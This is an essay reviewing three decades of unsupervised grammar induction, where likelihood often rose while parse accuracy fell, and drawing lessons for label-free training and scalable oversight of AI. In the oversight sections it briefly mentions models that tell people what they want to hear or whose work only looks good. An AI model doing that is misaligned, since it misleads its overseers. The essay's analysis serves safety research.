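# What unsupervised grammar induction implies for training AI without labels

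## Grammar induction, likelihood and training without labels

Grammar induction is the task of learning a language's syntactic structure from sentences without parse trees. Attempts go back to the early 1960s. From the early 1990s, a common approach was to define a family of probabilistic grammars and look for the one that made a large body of raw text most probable. Part of the appeal was practical, because a parser that learns from labeled examples needs linguists to parse sentences by hand first. The Stanford NLP Group notes on its project page that such parsers cover only a handful of languages and genres. Researchers were also curious about how children learn grammar. A program that learns grammar from raw text does not prove that children learn the same way, as Clark and Lappin (2010) caution in *Unsupervised Learning and Grammar Induction*, but it gives some idea of what kinds of learning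 could work.

Some AI researchers now want to train language models in a similar way, in the hope of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge. They propose replacing human labels with a label-free objective, a training score that depends only on unlabelled inputs and the model's own outputs or activations. Grammar induction is an older attempt of the same kind, and over three decades the training score often rose while the parse trees got no better or got worse. It is unclear how much concern this should raise about the newer methods, because a modern language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that a grammar from 1992 lacked.

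### Parse trees and their scores

A constituency tree divides a sentence into nested phrases, and a dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it modifies or completes. Noji (2016) illustrates both in *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* with the sentence "Mary met the senator". In the constituency tree, "the senator" is inside "met the senator", which is inside the whole sentence. In the dependency tree, "Mary" and "senator" depend on "met", "the" depends on "senator", and "met" is the root, which has no head.

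A treebank is a collection of sentences for which linguists have drawn such trees by hand. The standard one for English is the Penn Treebank. Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, used its Wall Street Journal portion, which has 49,208 sentences. In grammar induction, the treebank is supposed to play no part in training. Researchers use it to measure accuracy, which means agreement with the linguists' trees.

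The usual measure for constituency trees is bracketing F1. Precision P is the share of the parser's phrases that also occur in the treebank tree, and recall R is the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P+R), the formula in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022). Suppose a parser splits Noji's sentence into "Mary met" and "the senator". If the whole sentence counts as a phrase, the parser has proposed three phrases and two are right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. Many evaluations leave out the whole-sentence phrase because every parser gets it right, and the same tree then scores 50%. For comparison, Clark and Lappin give F-scores of about 88% and 91% for two well-known parsers that learned from treebank trees.

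For dependency trees the measure is attachment accuracy, the share of words to which the parser gives the right head. Linguists disagree about which head is right in some cases. Some hold that "the", rather than "senator", is the head of "the senator". A parser that followed them would attach "the" to "met" and "senator" to "the", and two of its four attachments would count as errors. Noji calls this evaluation of induced trees flawed in some sense but uses it, as most of the field does. The hidden structure that the designers want the parser to find is partly a convention here, so a low score does not always mean that the parser has produced nonsense.

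### Likelihood when the trees are hidden

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewrite rules, each with a probability. For example, one rule rewrites a sentence as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another rewrites a verb phrase as a verb followed by a noun phrase. The probabilities of the rules that expand the same symbol add up to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it.

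The likelihood of a sentence is the sum of those products over every tree that the grammar allows for the sentence. Training tries to maximize the logarithm of this sum, added up over the corpus:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log Σ_z p(xᵢ, z | θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence, z runs over its possible trees and θ stands for the rule probabilities. Nothing in the formula depends on which tree is correct. For example, a three-word sentence might have two possible trees, with the grammar giving the linguists' tree a probability of 0.010 and the other tree 0.002. The likelihood is then 0.012, and a parser that outputs the most probable tree is right. If the rule probabilities change so that the two figures become 0.003 and 0.015, the likelihood rises by half, to 0.018, but the parser is now wrong.

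With a treebank, estimating the rule probabilities only requires counting how often each rule occurs. Without trees, expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate them from fractional counts, starting from some initial set of probabilities. The expectation step computes how probable each possible tree for each sentence is under the current grammar and weights the counts accordingly, so each use of a rule in a tree with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 to that rule's count. (The number of trees grows exponentially with sentence length, but the inside-outside algorithm computes the totals without listing the trees.) The maximization step resets each rule's probability to its share of the total count for all rules that expand the same symbol, and then EM repeats both steps.

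Noji gives the standard result that each round of this procedure raises the likelihood until the procedure converges, but it may converge to a local optimum, a grammar that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. There is no such guarantee for F1 or attachment accuracy, and the procedure could not detect a fall in either because the trees stay hidden.

PCFGs were hard to learn this way, and much of the later work moved to dependency trees and to the dependency model with valence (DMV), which Dan Klein and Christopher Manning introduced in 2004. In this model, each head word generates its dependents outward to the left and right. At each step on either side, the model either stops or adds another dependent. The probability of stopping depends on the head, the side, and whether the head already has a dependent on that side. The choice of the next dependent depends on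 the head and the side. Valence is the number of dependents a head tends to take. An English verb typically has one dependent to its left, the subject, and several to its right, and the stopping probabilities can capture this.

The inputs to the DMV are usually part-of-speech tags instead of words, which makes learning easier but discards information. Noji gives the example of "eat sushi with tuna" and "eat sushi with chopsticks". The phrases need different trees because "with tuna" describes the sushi, while "with chopsticks" describes the eating. But both may be tagged verb, noun, adposition, noun, and a model given only the tags has to parse them the same way. This is a small case of misspecification, in which the model family cannot represent how the data really arise.

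According to Liang and Klein, the basic difficulty is that the learner's updates depend only on the distribution of the sentences, while the error people care about depends on the distribution of the trees.

### Supervision beyond human ability

Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, and developers then shape their behaviour with human demonstrations and preferences. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. On tasks where they cannot, the labels become unreliable, and training on them may do harm. When Anthropic introduced one of the label-free methods, it warned that the usual approach might produce models that tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong, or whose work looks good on the surface but is very different from what the developers intended. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's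 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as aligning models that are smarter than humans.

One response is to train on easy problems that people can still check and hope that the behaviour carries over to hard ones. Another, described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), is to use no ground-truth labels at all. Elicitation here means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, rather than teaching it something new. For example, if a pretrained model already has an internal notion of which proofs are valid, training only has to find that notion and connect it to the output.

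The label-free objectives discussed here fall into two families. The first looks for labels that are consistent with each other. Internal coherence maximization, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable according to the model. Contrast-consistent search looks in a model's activations for a direction that separates contradictory statements. The second family rewards agreement among a model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a sampled answer earns a reward if it matches the model's most frequent answer to the same question.

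The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the first of these families among its research priorities, under the name consistency training. Its reason is that many alignment methods rely on supervised learning, and consistency training could extend them to tasks where the truth is hard to measure. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* gives the example of advice on experimental design, where feedback comes only after somebody has run the experiment. In the same agenda, AISI warns that some consistency training methods could lead to misalignment, and that researchers would ideally know which ones in advance. It also lists the open theoretical question of whether consistency over any fixed-size set of questions is enough to ensure consistency overall. In general, the model itself would have to discover which other questions bear on a given answer.

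Grammar induction can give advance warning of problems with training AI without labels, because its researchers optimized scores that used no labels and could then check the results against treebanks. Tasks beyond human ability have no equivalent of a treebank.

### The argument in five premises

The inference from parsing to oversight runs as follows.

1. In grammar induction the training objective often rose without a rise in accuracy.
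2. The cause lay in the objective and the model, and not only in poor search.
3. Label-free objectives for language models share that cause.
4. The repairs that worked in grammar induction relied largely on human knowledge, and some of that knowledge is missing on tasks beyond human ability.
5. Greater capability alone does not close the gap between the score and accuracy.

Conclusion: a high label-free score is not by itself evidence of correct answers where humans cannot check.

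Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, so it is best treated as an inference to be tested. The nearest precursor is Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on what goes wrong when the thing one cares about is a hidden variable in a model that was fitted to something else. Steinhardt writes that if the model family contains the truth, then with enough data (and under some technical conditions) good prediction does recover the hidden variable. If the family does not contain the truth, things can go wrong quickly. Steinhardt imagines a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy, using data that leave out the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, and the model may attribute this to any recorded factor that correlates with temperature. It can predict the purchases quite well and still be wrong about the tastes. Labelling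 a variable "utility" does not make it the consumer's utility, and presumably labelling one "parse tree" does not make it the sentence's parse tree. Steinhardt connects the point to AI alignment and takes examples from semantic parsing and machine translation, but not from grammar induction.

AISI asks whether translating an unknown language without supervision could serve as a model for supervising superhuman abilities. Klein, who worked on the DMV and the 2008 error analysis, also introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 with Steinhardt and two other coauthors.

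Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims, and they need separating because the lesson for language models depends on why the parsers failed. If EM merely got stuck on poor grammars, the lesson would be to search better, which more computing power makes possible. Liang and Klein tested this by starting EM from a grammar they had estimated from the treebank. EM then raised the likelihood but lowered the accuracy, which a bad starting point cannot explain.

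Premise 3 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. In both grammar induction and label-free training, many hidden answers can satisfy the score, and the one that satisfies it best need not be the one the designers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most methods picked out the most salient feature, the one that stood out most strongly in the model's representations, even when the prompt clearly asked for a different one. This looks much like the problem in grammar induction. But label-free training can also succeed where a simple version of the argument implies it should fail. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that after training on majority votes, wrong majority answers on held-out problems became correct at about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. A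 score that is wrong about particular answers may still improve the model overall, and it is not clear that likelihood ever did this for parsers to the same degree.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as missing knowledge. People who cannot tell whether a hard mathematical claim is true still know that the claim and its negation cannot both be true. More generally, people may know what form correct answers take even for questions that are far too hard for them to answer, and consistency methods rely on this knowledge. Premise 4 is only that some of the useful human knowledge is missing, and whether the rest is enough is an empirical question.

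A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected to premise 5, arguing that a capable enough learner would not keep fitting a straight line to data that obviously follow a curve. It would try other kinds of model until it found one that fitted. On this view, misspecification is a weakness of crude learners and should fade as they improve. The reply has to be that the learner can still check only how well a model fits the observed data, and several good models may fit equally well while disagreeing about what is hidden.

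This conclusion is modest, and one could accept it without any interest in parsing, because a stand-in for accuracy needs validating before anyone relies on it. A cautious person would already accept that the score could rise while accuracy stays flat or falls. The grammar induction record might add a reason to expect this.

Agreement does carry some information about correctness. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from the finding that answers supported by many independent samples are more likely to be correct. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found on four sets of financial questions that 60% of all wrong answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more. These results are compatible. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, with high agreement on 72 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer with high agreement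 is then correct 86% of the time, and one with low agreement only 50% of the time. Yet most of the errors are in the high-agreement group, where agreement cannot distinguish them from correct answers. Calculating the 86% also requires gold labels, the answers known to be correct. On a task that nobody can mark, the figure is unknown, and a figure from an easier task may not carry over. Canavan and Shrivastava's group warns that where no evaluation on the real task is possible, a method's inadequacy may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

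## How often higher likelihood failed to bring better parses

Premise 1 rests on three kinds of experiment. Researchers have trained one model many times from different starting points and compared the finished parsers, tracked accuracy through a single training run, and compared different kinds of model. A result from one kind of experiment may not hold for another. For example, training might improve the parses in every run, but the final likelihoods could still be useless for choosing the best run.

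### Runs from different starting points

In 1992, Carroll and Charniak reported an early test of how much EM's starting point matters in *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora*. They wrote a small dependency grammar by hand, used it to generate about 10,000 words of artificial text as part-of-speech tags, and tried to recover the grammar from the text. Their program collected candidate rules from the shortest sentences first, estimated the rules' probabilities with the inside-outside algorithm, and deleted rules whose probability stayed very low. They called the results "uniformly awful". A pronoun has no dependents in the original grammar, but the most probable pronoun rule in the induced grammar made a verb depend on the pronoun, and the program had already deleted the correct rule.

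To find out whether this was bad luck, they took all the candidate rules from sentences of up to eight words and trained the rules' probabilities from 300 random starting points. They counted two grammars as the same if they had the same rules in the same order of probability. The 300 runs produced 300 different grammars, and none was correct.

Carroll and Charniak's result mostly shows a failure of search, not a fault in likelihood. The first grammar they found had a cross-entropy of 1.245 bits per word. (Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability of the text, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.) The correct grammar reached 1.220 when they trained it on the same sentences, so it had the better score, but EM did not find it. Misspecification cannot explain this, because the text came from a grammar of exactly the kind the program was looking for. Carroll and Charniak did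 not measure parsing accuracy across the 300 grammars, so their experiment leaves open whether the likelier ones parsed better. In a second experiment, they prohibited certain dependents, such as a verb depending on a pronoun, and six prohibitions were enough for the program to recover the whole grammar.

A toy example in the same paper shows a more serious problem with likelihood. The corpus consists of the five sentences "noun verb", "verb noun", "verb", "determiner noun verb" and "verb determiner noun". Carroll and Charniak expected a grammar in which the determiner depends on the noun. But a grammar in which the determiner and the noun both depend directly on the verb fits equally well, because both grammars give each sentence a probability of 0.2. After six iterations the program had eliminated all rules except those of these two grammars, and by the twentieth it had almost settled on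 the one they did not want. Better search would not have helped, because the two grammars have the same likelihood.

In *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure*, Smith (2006) measured the relation between likelihood and accuracy using a close replica of the DMV, with 5,301 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words for training and another 530 for testing. Before any training, Smith drew 100 models at random and compared the likelihood each gave to the training sentences with its attachment accuracy on the test sentences. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The model with the highest likelihood attached 21.9% of words correctly, compared with 39.5% for attaching every word to the next word.

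Random models are all bad, and Smith acknowledged that likelihood and accuracy might be correlated among likelier models. Smith therefore ran EM from each of the 100 random models. Training usually raised accuracy, often by a lot. But the trained models had similar likelihoods and widely scattered accuracies, and Smith found no clear relationship between the two.

A researcher who runs EM several times has to choose which run to keep. When Smith chose the run that parsed a set of treebank sentences best, the model scored 63.4% on the test sentences. Choosing by likelihood gave much worse results, which did not reliably improve with more runs. Some of the local optima that EM reached were good parsers, but a researcher without treebank trees could not have picked them out.

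Later work found a stronger relation with a different model. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Depth-bounding is effective*, induced PCFGs from words instead of tags and used random sampling instead of EM. They also tried limiting how deeply phrases could nest in the middle of other phrases, because people find deep nesting of this kind hard to process. They did 20 runs with a limit of two levels, 20 with three and 20 with no limit, on newspaper sentences of up to 20 words. Across the 60 runs, the correlation between likelihood and F1 was 0.39 (p = 0.007).

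A correlation of 0.39 means that likelihood accounts for about 15% of the variance in F1. The correlation also pools three settings, so some of it could reflect differences between the settings rather than between runs of the same model. Jin and colleagues call likelihood "noisy and unreliable" but think it good enough for a preliminary selection. From the runs limited to two levels, they kept the ten with the highest likelihood and combined their parses, splitting each phrase where the pooled samples most often split it. This gave an F1 of 65.4, against 63.4 for the best single run. Leaving the best run out of the pool made almost no difference (65.3). So they needed likelihood only to exclude the worst runs, which is easier than finding the best one.

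### Accuracy during a single run

A weak correlation between finished runs would matter less if each run at least improved the parses. In the classic experiment on this question, also from 1992, Pereira and Schabes (*Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*) trained the same random initial grammar twice, once on raw text and once on text with brackets marking the treebank's phrases. The algorithm was the same both times, except that with brackets it summed only over trees whose phrases did not cross a bracket.

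Pereira and Schabes used 770 transcribed sentences from people asking about air travel, reduced to part-of-speech tags. They trained one grammar on raw text and another on bracketed text, using 700 sentences for training and 70 for testing. Each grammar started with all 4,095 rules that can be built from 15 phrase categories and 48 tags. After 75 iterations, the cross-entropy of the raw text was about 2.95 under the raw-text grammar and 2.97 under the bracketed-text grammar, so their likelihoods were nearly equal, with the first very slightly higher. On the test sentences, bracketing accuracy was 37.35% for the raw-text grammar and 90.36% for the bracketed-text grammar.

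Bracketing accuracy is the share of a parser's phrases that do not cross a phrase in the treebank. It is more lenient than F1, because a phrase that the treebank lacks still counts as correct if it crosses nothing. That makes 37% a very low score. For a rough comparison, Schabes, Roth and Osborne, in *Parsing the Wall Street Journal with the Inside-Outside Algorithm* (1993), found that trees which always branch to the right score 70% on newspaper sentences shorter than 15 words. (Bracketed training reached 90.2% on the same sentences, so the earlier result with brackets was not peculiar to questions about flights.)

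The cross-entropy of the raw text fell throughout the unbracketed run, while accuracy showed no overall improvement. The grammar learned from raw text put "Francisco" and the full stop together in a phrase, because a noun very often comes just before the final punctuation. Pereira and Schabes expected raw text to produce phrases made of a subject pronoun and the following verb for the same reason. A grammar that captures these regularities of English predicts the text better, but the resulting groups aren't what linguists mean by phrases.

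The main experiment used a single random start and a small test set, but neither seems likely to matter much given the 53-point gap. The experiment is also more informative than Carroll and Charniak's 300 runs, because its bracketed run showed that the model family contained a grammar with good parses, and its raw run found a different grammar with almost the same likelihood.

Pereira and Schabes saw something similar with an artificial language of palindromes. Raw training usually got stuck, but for a couple of starting points and training sets it ended with a somewhat better cross-entropy than bracketed training. Even so, accuracy on new sentences was above 90% after bracketed training in every case, and between 15% and 69% after raw training. The training sets were small (100 sentences in the run they describe in detail), so overfitting is possible.

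Smith's thesis records the course of training in more detail, for three starting points. One start made every possible tree for a sentence equally probable. EM then lowered the cross-entropy from 30.60 to 26.07 bits, but attachment accuracy fell from 31.0% to 22.7%. Another start, roughly the one Klein and Manning used for the DMV, favoured links between nearby words. This time the cross-entropy fell from 30.95 to 25.15 bits and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 41.6%. Nearly all of that gain came in the first 35 iterations. Smith continued the run to iteration 850, and accuracy drifted down by 0.3 points while the cross-entropy improved very slightly.

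The third start had a milder preference for nearby words and ended at 22.7%, like the first. Smith took this as a sign that the choice of start was precarious, since two ways of expressing the same idea had led to such different parsers.

The run with the best parses also had the best final cross-entropy, so choosing by likelihood would still have picked the best parser of the three. In the first run, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 59.0% when the score ignores which word of a linked pair is the head. The parser was finding more of the right pairs but getting more of their directions wrong. Some of the fall in directed accuracy may therefore come from disputed conventions about heads.

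Part-of-speech tagging gave equally mixed results. The usual model is a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden structure is a sequence of tags, each tag depends on the previous one, and each word depends on its own tag. In 1994, Bernard Merialdo estimated a tagger from hand-tagged text and then continued training it on raw text. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) cites this work as a case in which likelihood improved while the model moved away from its supervised starting point. David Elworthy, also in 1994, described three curves that accuracy could follow as EM trained the same kind of model. Accuracy could rise fairly steadily, peak after a few iterations and then decline, or fall from the start. Which of these happened depended largely on how good the initial tagger was, and good taggers tended to get worse.

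### A model whose parses improved with its likelihood

The best evidence against a general divergence comes from the constituent-context model. In 2002 Klein and Manning, in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, reported "a reliable correspondence between the maximized objective and parsing accuracy". Their model has no rewrite rules. It looks at every span of consecutive words in a sentence and treats each span either as a phrase or as a non-phrase. For each span it generates the tags inside and the pair of tags on either side, with one set of probabilities for phrases and another for non-phrases:

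P(S, B) = P(B) Π P(αᵢⱼ | Bᵢⱼ) P(xᵢⱼ | Bᵢⱼ)

S is the sentence and B is the bracketing, which records whether each span is a phrase. αᵢⱼ is the sequence of tags between positions i and j, xᵢⱼ is the pair of neighbouring tags, and the product runs over all spans. P(B) gives equal probability to all binary trees and zero to any other bracketing, so phrases cannot partly overlap. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", for example, the span "in September" contains a preposition and a noun, and its context is a verb on the left and the end of the sentence on the right. If EM raises the probability of that context for phrases, other sequences that occur in it become more likely to count as phrases in the next round.

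Klein and Manning ran EM on 7,422 newspaper sentences of up to ten words, represented by their treebank tags. The model reached an F1 of 71.1, compared with 30 for random trees, 60 for right-branching trees, and a maximum of about 87 for binary trees. They plotted F1 and likelihood after every iteration, and neither fell before the model converged at iteration 38. They called this surprising and noted that Pereira and Schabes had found otherwise for PCFGs. The share of noun phrases the model recovered rose sharply and then fell slowly, but gains on verb phrases, prepositional phrases and embedded sentences offset the decline.

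The result was also fairly robust. Raising or lowering the smoothing tenfold changed F1 by at most one point. Replacing the treebank's tags with word classes induced automatically from raw text lowered F1 to 63.2, which was still better than right-branching trees.

This is a counterexample to any claim that likelihood and accuracy must diverge during training. But the procedure is deterministic, so the plot shows only one path from one starting point. It does not show whether likelihood would have picked the best of several finished models, as it failed to do for Smith's parsers. Klein and Manning also had to choose the starting point carefully, because they found that equal probabilities for all binary trees favoured balanced trees and led the model to group subjects with verbs. These groups disappeared when they switched to a start that gave lopsided trees more weight.

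They also showed that some early failures were less informative than they seem, because a model that parses badly even with labels cannot parse well without them, however much its likelihood rises. They repeated Carroll and Charniak's approach on newspaper text, using a dependency grammar in which all rules began equally probable, and it scored 48.2. (They describe the original experiment as using Penn Treebank tags, although Carroll and Charniak's text was artificial.) The same type of grammar scored only 53.5 when they estimated it from treebank trees, while an ordinary treebank PCFG scored 82.1.

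Both search and the objective seem to be partly responsible. A year earlier, Klein and Manning had written in *Natural Language Grammar Induction using a Constituent-Context Model* that the truth was "somewhere in between". They noted that a uniform start beats most random ones, which suggests that search matters, but also that EM can raise the likelihood of a linguistically sound grammar while making its parses worse.

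### Better language models, worse parsers

Comparisons between model families usually use perplexity, which is another form of likelihood. A perplexity of 100 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 100 equally probable words, so lower is better. Kim and colleagues measured both perplexity and F1 on the Penn Treebank for several neural models, all trained on words without punctuation.

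Two of these, PRPN and ON, are neural language models with an internal gating mechanism from which a tree can be read. The neural PCFG is an ordinary PCFG whose rule probabilities come from a neural network, so similar symbols can share information. The compound PCFG adds a vector for each sentence that shifts all the rule probabilities, which lets one part of a sentence influence another. Kim and colleagues also used each model's trees to train a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), a more flexible model that generates words and tree together. They then fine-tuned the RNNG on a lower bound of the likelihood, without giving it trees.

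| Source of the trees | Perplexity | F1 | Perplexity of fine-tuned RNNG | F1 of fine-tuned RNNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 87.1 | 47.9 | 90.1 | 51.6 |
| ON | 87.2 | 50.0 | 89.9 | 55.1 |
| Neural PCFG | 252.6 | 52.6 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Compound PCFG | 196.3 | 60.1 | 83.7 | 66.9 |

Among the original models, PRPN and ON predict words about as well as a standard neural language model without trees, which had a perplexity of 86.2. Both PCFGs are much worse at predicting words but better at parsing. These F1 scores come from the best of four runs. The averages over all four runs are closer together, at 47.3 for PRPN, 48.1 for ON, 50.8 for the neural PCFG and 55.2 for the compound PCFG.

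The tools compared here are very different. A PCFG can use the preceding words only through the tree, so its poor perplexity is no surprise. Kim and colleagues mention stronger evidence in a footnote. They made one addition to the compound PCFG, letting it choose each word partly on the basis of the words before it, through an ordinary neural language model. Perplexity improved greatly, almost matching the standard language model's, but F1 fell sharply to about 25, compared with 19 for random trees and 39.5 for right-branching trees. Presumably the tree mattered less once the model had another way to predict the words, though Kim and colleagues do not test this.

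In the rest of their results, higher likelihood came with better parses. The neural PCFG makes the same assumptions about language as a traditional one, but they could not get a traditional PCFG above an F1 of 35 despite an extensive search for good settings, and its training perplexity was much worse. Better optimization of the same likelihood seems to have brought better parses, as someone who blamed the early failures on search would have predicted. The compound PCFG also improved on the neural PCFG in both F1 and perplexity.

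The fine-tuned RNNGs fit this pattern. Fine-tuning improved perplexity and F1 for all four sources of trees, and in the last two columns of the table the rankings by perplexity and F1 are the same. Even for an RNNG that had learned from treebank trees, F1 rose slightly, from 71.9 to 72.8, as perplexity fell from 80.6 to 78.3. So likelihood can be a decent guide when the architecture stays fixed and the trees are already reasonable. The second condition matters because the same kind of model did not even beat right-branching trees when it learned from scratch on this text. Kim and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned scores are optimistic, because they used F1 on treebank sentences to pick the runs that supplied the trees.

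Low F1 can partly reflect the treebank's conventions, so it helps that the paper includes a test that does not use the treebank's trees. The model is given two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is", and should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. The standard language model got 60.9% right. An RNNG trained on the compound PCFG's trees got 70.0% before any fine-tuning, although its perplexity was worse (89.8 against 86.2).

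### How general the divergence was

Premise 1 is true as worded, because it says "often" rather than "always". We can't put a percentage on "often" because the measurements come from a handful of experiments on English, many of them on very short sentences, and researchers may have been more inclined to report runs where likelihood and parse quality diverged than runs where they didn't. But the failures span PCFGs, dependency models, taggers and neural models over almost thirty years, so they are not specific to one algorithm.

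How well likelihood predicted parse accuracy depended on the model. Likelihood was nearly useless for choosing among Smith's dependency parsers and modestly useful for Jin and colleagues' grammars, while in the constituent-context model it rose in step with accuracy. The source of the extra likelihood also mattered. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, parses tended to improve when the same kind of grammar fit the data better, but they got much worse when the model was given a way to predict words without the tree.

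## Why the likeliest grammar was not the intended one

When higher likelihood did not bring better parses, EM may have missed the best grammar, or there may have been too little text to identify it. But if the likeliest grammar was itself wrong, neither better search nor more text would help. Liang and Klein divided an unsupervised parser's error into four parts to study these causes separately.

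### Four kinds of error

Let p be the true joint distribution of sentences and their trees. Liang and Klein measure the discrepancy between two distributions as the error of a parser that relies on one of them when the sentences and trees come from the other. The division then needs four grammars from the same model family:

- G₁ is the grammar that EM ends with.
- G₂ has the highest likelihood of any grammar on the training sentences.
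- G₃ has the highest expected likelihood on unlimited text.
- G₄ ties with G₃ on unlimited text, and of all the grammars in the tie it has the smallest discrepancy from p.

| Error | Discrepancy between | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | G₁ and G₂ | Better search |
| Estimation | G₂ and G₃ | More sentences |
| Identifiability | G₃ and G₄ | Some reason, from outside the sentences, to prefer one of the tied grammars |
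| Approximation | G₄ and p | A different model or a different objective |

Approximation error comes partly from the limits of the model family and partly from judging grammars only by the probability they assign to sentences. The second source matters most for premise 2. G₄ is the best parser among the likeliest grammars, but the family may contain a better parser with a lower likelihood. With treebank trees, one could find it by maximizing the joint probability of sentences and trees.

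### Starting from the right answer

To study approximation error, Liang and Klein used the test described earlier, in which EM starts from probabilities estimated from the treebank. They ran EM for 100 iterations on a part-of-speech tagger, a PCFG and the DMV. For all three models, likelihood rose and accuracy fell.

Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2010), in *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, repeated the test with the DMV, using training sets with different limits on sentence length. With sentences of up to 45 words, EM lost 19.1 percentage points of attachment accuracy from its treebank start. Viterbi training, which counts rules only in the most probable tree for each sentence instead of spreading the counts over all possible trees, lost at most 3.7 points. It is cruder than EM and has a different objective, but it also moved away from the correct trees.

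EM adjusts hundreds of thousands of probabilities at once, so to find out what it was changing, Liang and Klein compared the parses after successive iterations and fitted a second model to estimate which pieces of structure had replaced which. Mostly, EM had made the hidden structure more regular. For example, the treebank tags nouns that modify other nouns, such as "stock-index", sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives. EM tended to make them all adjectives. One hidden tag at first contained only the symbol "#" but soon included words like "Oct." and "Chapter", which also come before numbers. The PCFG began to treat infinitives such as "to leave" as prepositional phrases.

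The DMV drifted toward trees in which each word has about the same number of dependents. In the phrase "the old senator", for example, the treebank makes both "the" and "old" depend on "senator". Suppose every phrase in the corpus had the tags determiner, adjective, noun. With a chain, in which "the" depends on "old" and "old" on "senator", the model could predict this sequence with a probability of 1. With the treebank's structure, the probability would be at most 1/16. The determiner and the adjective would both be drawn from the noun's single distribution over dependents, which gives at most 1/2 × 1/2. The same stopping probability would also apply after the first dependent, where the model must continue, and after the second, where it must stop, which gives at most another 1/2 × 1/2. In Liang and Klein's run on real text, the variance in the number of dependents per noun fell from 1.38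 to 0.41.

Some of these changes are harmless, and a few may be improvements on an inconsistent treebank. But EM made all of them because they raised the probability the model assigns to the text. In a phrase like "will probably leave", EM moved the adverb from "will" to "leave". A modal verb always needs another verb and only sometimes has an adverb, so the text becomes more probable if modals always have exactly one dependent. A linguist would choose between the two analyses for largely different reasons.

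Spitkovsky's group also constructed a case in which fitting the correct trees makes the DMV parse poorly. Every sentence is the same word repeated three times. In half of the sentences each word depends on the one before it, and in the other half on the one after it. The DMV models left and right dependents separately, so it cannot represent that all links in a sentence point the same way. After training on the correct trees, it gives the two correct structures and three wrong ones equal probability, and on average it gets 40% of attachments right. A model that always used the first kind of tree would give the other correct trees zero probability but get 50% of attachments right, and more data would not change either figure.

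### What more text and better search can fix

Liang and Klein then removed the approximation error so they could study the other errors. They estimated a model from the treebank and used that model to generate artificial text. The model family now contained the true distribution, and they could check how closely EM recovered it.

Estimation error shrank as the amount of text grew. For the tagger, the average difference between the true probabilities and those EM reached from a good start was between 0.022 and 0.049 with 500 sentences, and between 0.002 and 0.004 with 500,000. These figures are bounds because computing the exact difference would mean trying every way of matching up the hidden tags.

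Optimization error also shrank, which surprised Liang and Klein. They compared EM from the good start with EM from nearly uniform probabilities, which gave it no linguistic hints. With enough artificial text, both starts reached about 90% accuracy for the tagger and 85% for the DMV. The PCFG was still about 10 points worse from the uniform start, but they expected more text to reduce the gap. They suggest that more examples make the likelihood surface smoother and easier to search. Carroll and Charniak's 300 failed runs used only about 10,000 words.

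This is strong evidence for premise 2. When the text really came from a DMV, ordinary EM with a neutral start learned to parse it well. On real newspaper text, Spitkovsky's group found that the same model with a uniform start remained a poor parser under ordinary EM, whatever the limit on sentence length. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but search alone can hardly explain the difference. Even from a linguistically informed start, ordinary EM's accuracy peaked at 44.3% with training sentences of up to 15 words and fell when longer ones were added. The group attributes this fall to the DMV giving too much probability to unlikely structures. Long sentences have so many possible trees that the wrong ones gradually dominate the counts.

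Statisticians have found the same division between errors in other models with hidden labels. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) studied models that infer labels by combining several noisy sources, and asked whether a user should pay for a few labelled examples or collect many unlabelled ones. They split the error into bias and variance, and found that when the model is misspecified, learning from unlabelled data alone adds a bias that learning from labels does not. They also derived a correction that provably removes this bias in certain cases.

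### Words that go together and phrases

In *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar* (1995), de Marcken used the phrase "walking on ice" to explain why the likeliest grammar would group words differently from a linguist. Linguists group "on ice" together because it can be moved as a unit, as in "it is on ice that I walked", while "walking on" cannot be moved in a similar way. In *Distributional Phrase Structure Induction*, Klein and Manning make the more general point that linguists rely on substitution and varying contexts, while grammar induction usually judges phrases by their effect on likelihood.

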